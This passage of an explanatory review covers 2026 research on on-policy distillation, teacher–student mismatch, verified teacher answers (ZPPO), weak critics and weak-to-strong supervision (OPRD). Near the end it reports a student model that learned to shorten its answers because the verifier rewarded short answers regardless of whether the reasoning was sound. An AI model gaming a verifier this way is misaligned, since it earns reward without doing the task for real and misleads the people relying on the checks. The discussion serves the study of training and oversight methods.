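In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, students learned more from GPT-4's answers than from GPT-3.5's. In on-policy distillation, however, a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with two different teachers. One was JustRL-1.5B, the same model after further reinforcement learning, and the other was the 7-billion-parameter model from the student's own series, which was slightly better at mathematics than JustRL-1.5B. The student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and JustRL-1.5B when trained with that teacher, but didn't improve at all with the larger one.

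Li and colleagues argue that the student could learn nothing new from the large teacher because both had learned from the same data. They tested this by reversing the experiment and making JustRL-1.5B the student. When the teacher was JustRL-1.5B's own version from before reinforcement learning, the student lost everything that reinforcement learning had added. It fell to about the same level with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, even though that teacher scored higher than JustRL-1.5B. Both teachers moved the student towards the same way of reasoning, and the student did not gain the larger teacher's extra ability.

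Given one correct and one incorrect solution by the student in the first experiment, the large teacher still gave the correct one a higher average score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL-1.5B. Li and colleagues suspect that the large teacher's scores for individual tokens pushed the student in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they haven't tested this.

They also examined how similarly the teacher and student reason, by comparing two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly comparable scores. One had been trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, and the student was also a base model. That teacher worked better, and its likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start. Zhao and colleagues used this kind of overlap to predict when old drafts would beat fresh ones.

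*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also reports a case in which the most capable of four teachers was the least effective. It proposes that an effective teacher gives higher probabilities to the tokens in a student's correct drafts than to those in its incorrect ones. This explanation can't be complete, because the large teacher that failed in Li and colleagues' experiment did give higher probabilities to the tokens in correct drafts.

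Bao and colleagues found that a teacher's size matters separately from its ability. A 7-billion-parameter student reached 77.5% with a fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, but only 73.8% with a partly trained 3-billion-parameter teacher, although the second teacher scored slightly higher on the same test. Their smallest student did best with the 3-billion-parameter teacher and did worse with the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter teachers.

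Li and colleagues fixed a bad match between student and teacher by first training the student with SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's answers. RLfR starts in a similar way, so its students may already be well matched to their teacher. Such SFT can harm a student that is stronger than its teacher. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, SFT on answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher lowered every student to about the teacher's level, and later on-policy distillation didn't undo the drop. The 14-billion-parameter student ended up 19.4 points worse.

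A teacher that edits drafts might be less sensitive to mismatch with the student than one that scores tokens, because an editor can adapt its correction to a draft it would never have written. Nobody seems to have compared the two using the same teacher-student pairs.

### Checking the teacher's answers

In RLfR, every refinement goes into the reward whether or not it is an improvement. A developer could instead check the teacher's work and use only what passes. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a project at Nvidia, do this with answers that the teacher writes from the question alone, rather than with edits of the student's drafts. Their method, ZPPO, works on questions that the student gets wrong more than half the time:

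1. The student and a frozen teacher each answer the question several times.
2. A grader marks all the answers, and the method discards the teacher's wrong ones.
3. A new prompt shows the student the question with one correct answer from the teacher and one wrong answer of its own. The order is random, and the prompt says that one of the two is correct but not which.
4. The student answers the question again with these as references.
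5. Reinforcement learning updates the student according to whether its new answers are right.

A second type of prompt lists the student's wrong answers and labels them all as wrong. The method also stores difficult questions and reuses each one until the student gets it right in at least half of its attempts or newer questions replace it.

The teacher's text appears only in the prompt, and the update applies only to tokens the student wrote. Even if a flawed teacher solution got past the grader, the student wouldn't train directly on its words. Training would reinforce the flaw only if the student used it in its own answer and still earned a reward.

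Lee, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models on questions about images, with a 27-billion-parameter teacher. These are the results for the smallest student, which has 0.8 billion parameters:

| Training | 16 image benchmarks | 10 text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 25.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 42.3 | 23.2 |
| GRPO | 45.5 | 28.7 |
| ZPPO | 50.3 | 33.1 |

All three trained students used the store of difficult questions. Distillation made the student worse on text, which wasn't part of the training, while ZPPO made it better. ZPPO helped larger students less, adding 9.3 points on the image benchmarks for the smallest student and 2.8 for one with 9 billion parameters.

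The grader is the weak point in ZPPO. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, but free-form answers need a judge, and ZPPO uses the teacher model for this. The teacher could therefore approve answers that contain the same kinds of mistakes it makes in its own.

Translation makes this harder because a sentence has many good translations and no single correct one to check against. RLfR could score each refinement with a reference-free version of COMET and reject those that score below the draft, but a changed name or number may barely change the score. A search for altered numbers could catch some of the errors that COMET misses, but it would miss an error like "Guri".

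Other methods apply a similar check to token scores. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines the teacher's preferences with a verdict on whether the student's whole answer was right, and describes an earlier method that uses that verdict to allow or block the teacher's updates. Like ZPPO, these methods need a way to tell which answers are correct.

### Critics weaker than the student

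The most capable models have no stronger teacher to learn from, and the people who supervise them may be unable to solve the problems they are supposed to judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that a weaker model comment on answers without having to solve the problem or give a verdict. The weaker model might help just by pointing out that an answer ignores one of the conditions in the question.

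In a first test without training, Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, answered a question, a related model with 3.8 billion parameters criticised the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. Accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests instruction-following. In a similar test with two Qwen3 models, accuracy on 60 competition problems rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

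These comparisons don't isolate the value of the critic. The baseline model answered once and never revised its work, so some of the improvement may come from having another try. A test by Jin and colleagues supports this. They reused critiques that had led the strong model to change a correct answer to a wrong one, and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. On IFEval, the rate was 77.8% with no revision, 88.0% with these bad critiques and 90.8% with normal ones, so most of the gain remained even when the critiques were bad. But on GPQA Diamond, the bad critiques eliminated the gain.

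In Jin and colleagues' training method, the student writes eight answers to each question, the weak model criticises them, and the student revises each one. They keep a critique if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. The student with the critique in its prompt then acts as the teacher for the same student without it, as in SDPO.

The filter doesn't require the first answer to be wrong, so a useful-looking critique of a correct answer can pass if the student ignores it.

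Accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and ended training near that level. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. That peak is about five questions above the start, and Jin and colleagues picked it using the same questions. They also didn't train a student on the correctness check alone, so it is unclear how much the critiques contributed.

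A critic can sometimes help with a problem it couldn't solve, which is encouraging for supervising stronger models. But the training relies on checking the revised answer, and the weak critic doesn't provide that check. Supervisors who can't tell whether an answer is right can't filter critiques this way, and unfiltered critiques can do harm. So far, the method is a way to get more out of a weak critic when the correct answers are already available.

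### A weak teacher with a verifier

Bao and colleagues found that a student can learn from a weaker teacher even when the update doesn't use correct answers. In every such pair they tested, the student's best score was higher than its teacher's. A teacher that scored 39.8% on mathematics raised the 14-billion-parameter student's score from roughly 72% to 77.7%. That teacher had itself been trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, and could apparently pass on some of what it had learned. But the student would eventually have got worse, and the researchers needed known answers to identify when it performed best. Training the student directly with reinforcement learning worked better than using any weak teacher.

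*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) combines the two sources. Its method, OPRD, trains the student by reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that checks each answer. At each token, the verifier's reward determines an update $g_t$, which lists how much to raise or lower the student's score for every possible next token. The weak teacher can only change the strength of parts of this update.

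To do so, the method compares the weak teacher with an earlier copy of itself from before its own reinforcement learning. The difference between their predictions gives a direction $d_t$, scaled to length 1, that represents what the teacher learned. OPRD then uses the update

$$\tilde{g}_t = g_t + \lambda\,(d_t \cdot g_t)\, d_t$$

with $\lambda$ normally set to 0.5. Take a simplified case with only two numbers, where the verifier's update is $(2, 1)$ and the teacher's direction is $(1, 0)$. The dot product is 2, so the new update is $(2,1) + 0.5 \times 2 \times (1,0) = (3,1)$. If the teacher had learned the exact opposite, its direction would be $(-1, 0)$ and the dot product would be −2, and the result would again be $(3,1)$. The teacher indicates which differences between tokens are important, and the verifier decides which way to move. (Early in training, OPRD phases in the boost for cases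 where the two disagree, because the student's first drafts make those less reliable.)

The table shows averages over five points in training for students with 8 billion parameters and teachers with 4 billion. The puzzles cover four types of logic and word problems.

| Training | Competition mathematics | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 26.0% | 5.0% |
| GRPO, verifier only | 39.4% | 41.8% |
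| On-policy distillation, teacher only | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| OPRD | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| The weak teacher itself | 38.7% | 44.7% |

An average over training reflects how quickly a method learns as well as its final performance. On-policy distillation improved quickly and then stalled near the teacher's level, while OPRD improved just as quickly and kept improving. In one experiment, a teacher that solved only 29% of its logic puzzles helped a student reach about 88%. Running the teacher and its earlier copy added about 12% to the training time.

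OPRD fails when the verifier provides no learning signal. As with GRPO, a question that the student gets wrong every time produces no update for the teacher to strengthen. Park and colleagues saw this with a 1.7-billion-parameter student that rarely gave a valid answer. The student stayed below 20% with OPRD but reached 40.5% with on-policy distillation from the same larger teacher.

The teacher's habits can still hurt the student's results. On a puzzle called Color Cube, the teacher had learned to write much shorter answers, so OPRD strengthened the part of each update that concerned length. The student's answers quickly became shorter, and it got stuck at 52.5%. When Park and colleagues compared the teacher with a copy saved after its answers had already shortened, the student reached 89.5%. Every rewarded answer in the first run had passed the verifier, but the verifier couldn't distinguish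 answers that succeeded because they were short from those that succeeded because their reasoning was good.

OPRD can work with a supervisor that is much weaker than the student and wrong about many details, provided the verifier is reliable. This suits programming and mathematics, where checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, but it helps much less with judging a long research plan or a piece of advice. A mistaken verifier would be worse than a mistaken teacher, because OPRD would strengthen parts of the updates that the verifier got wrong.
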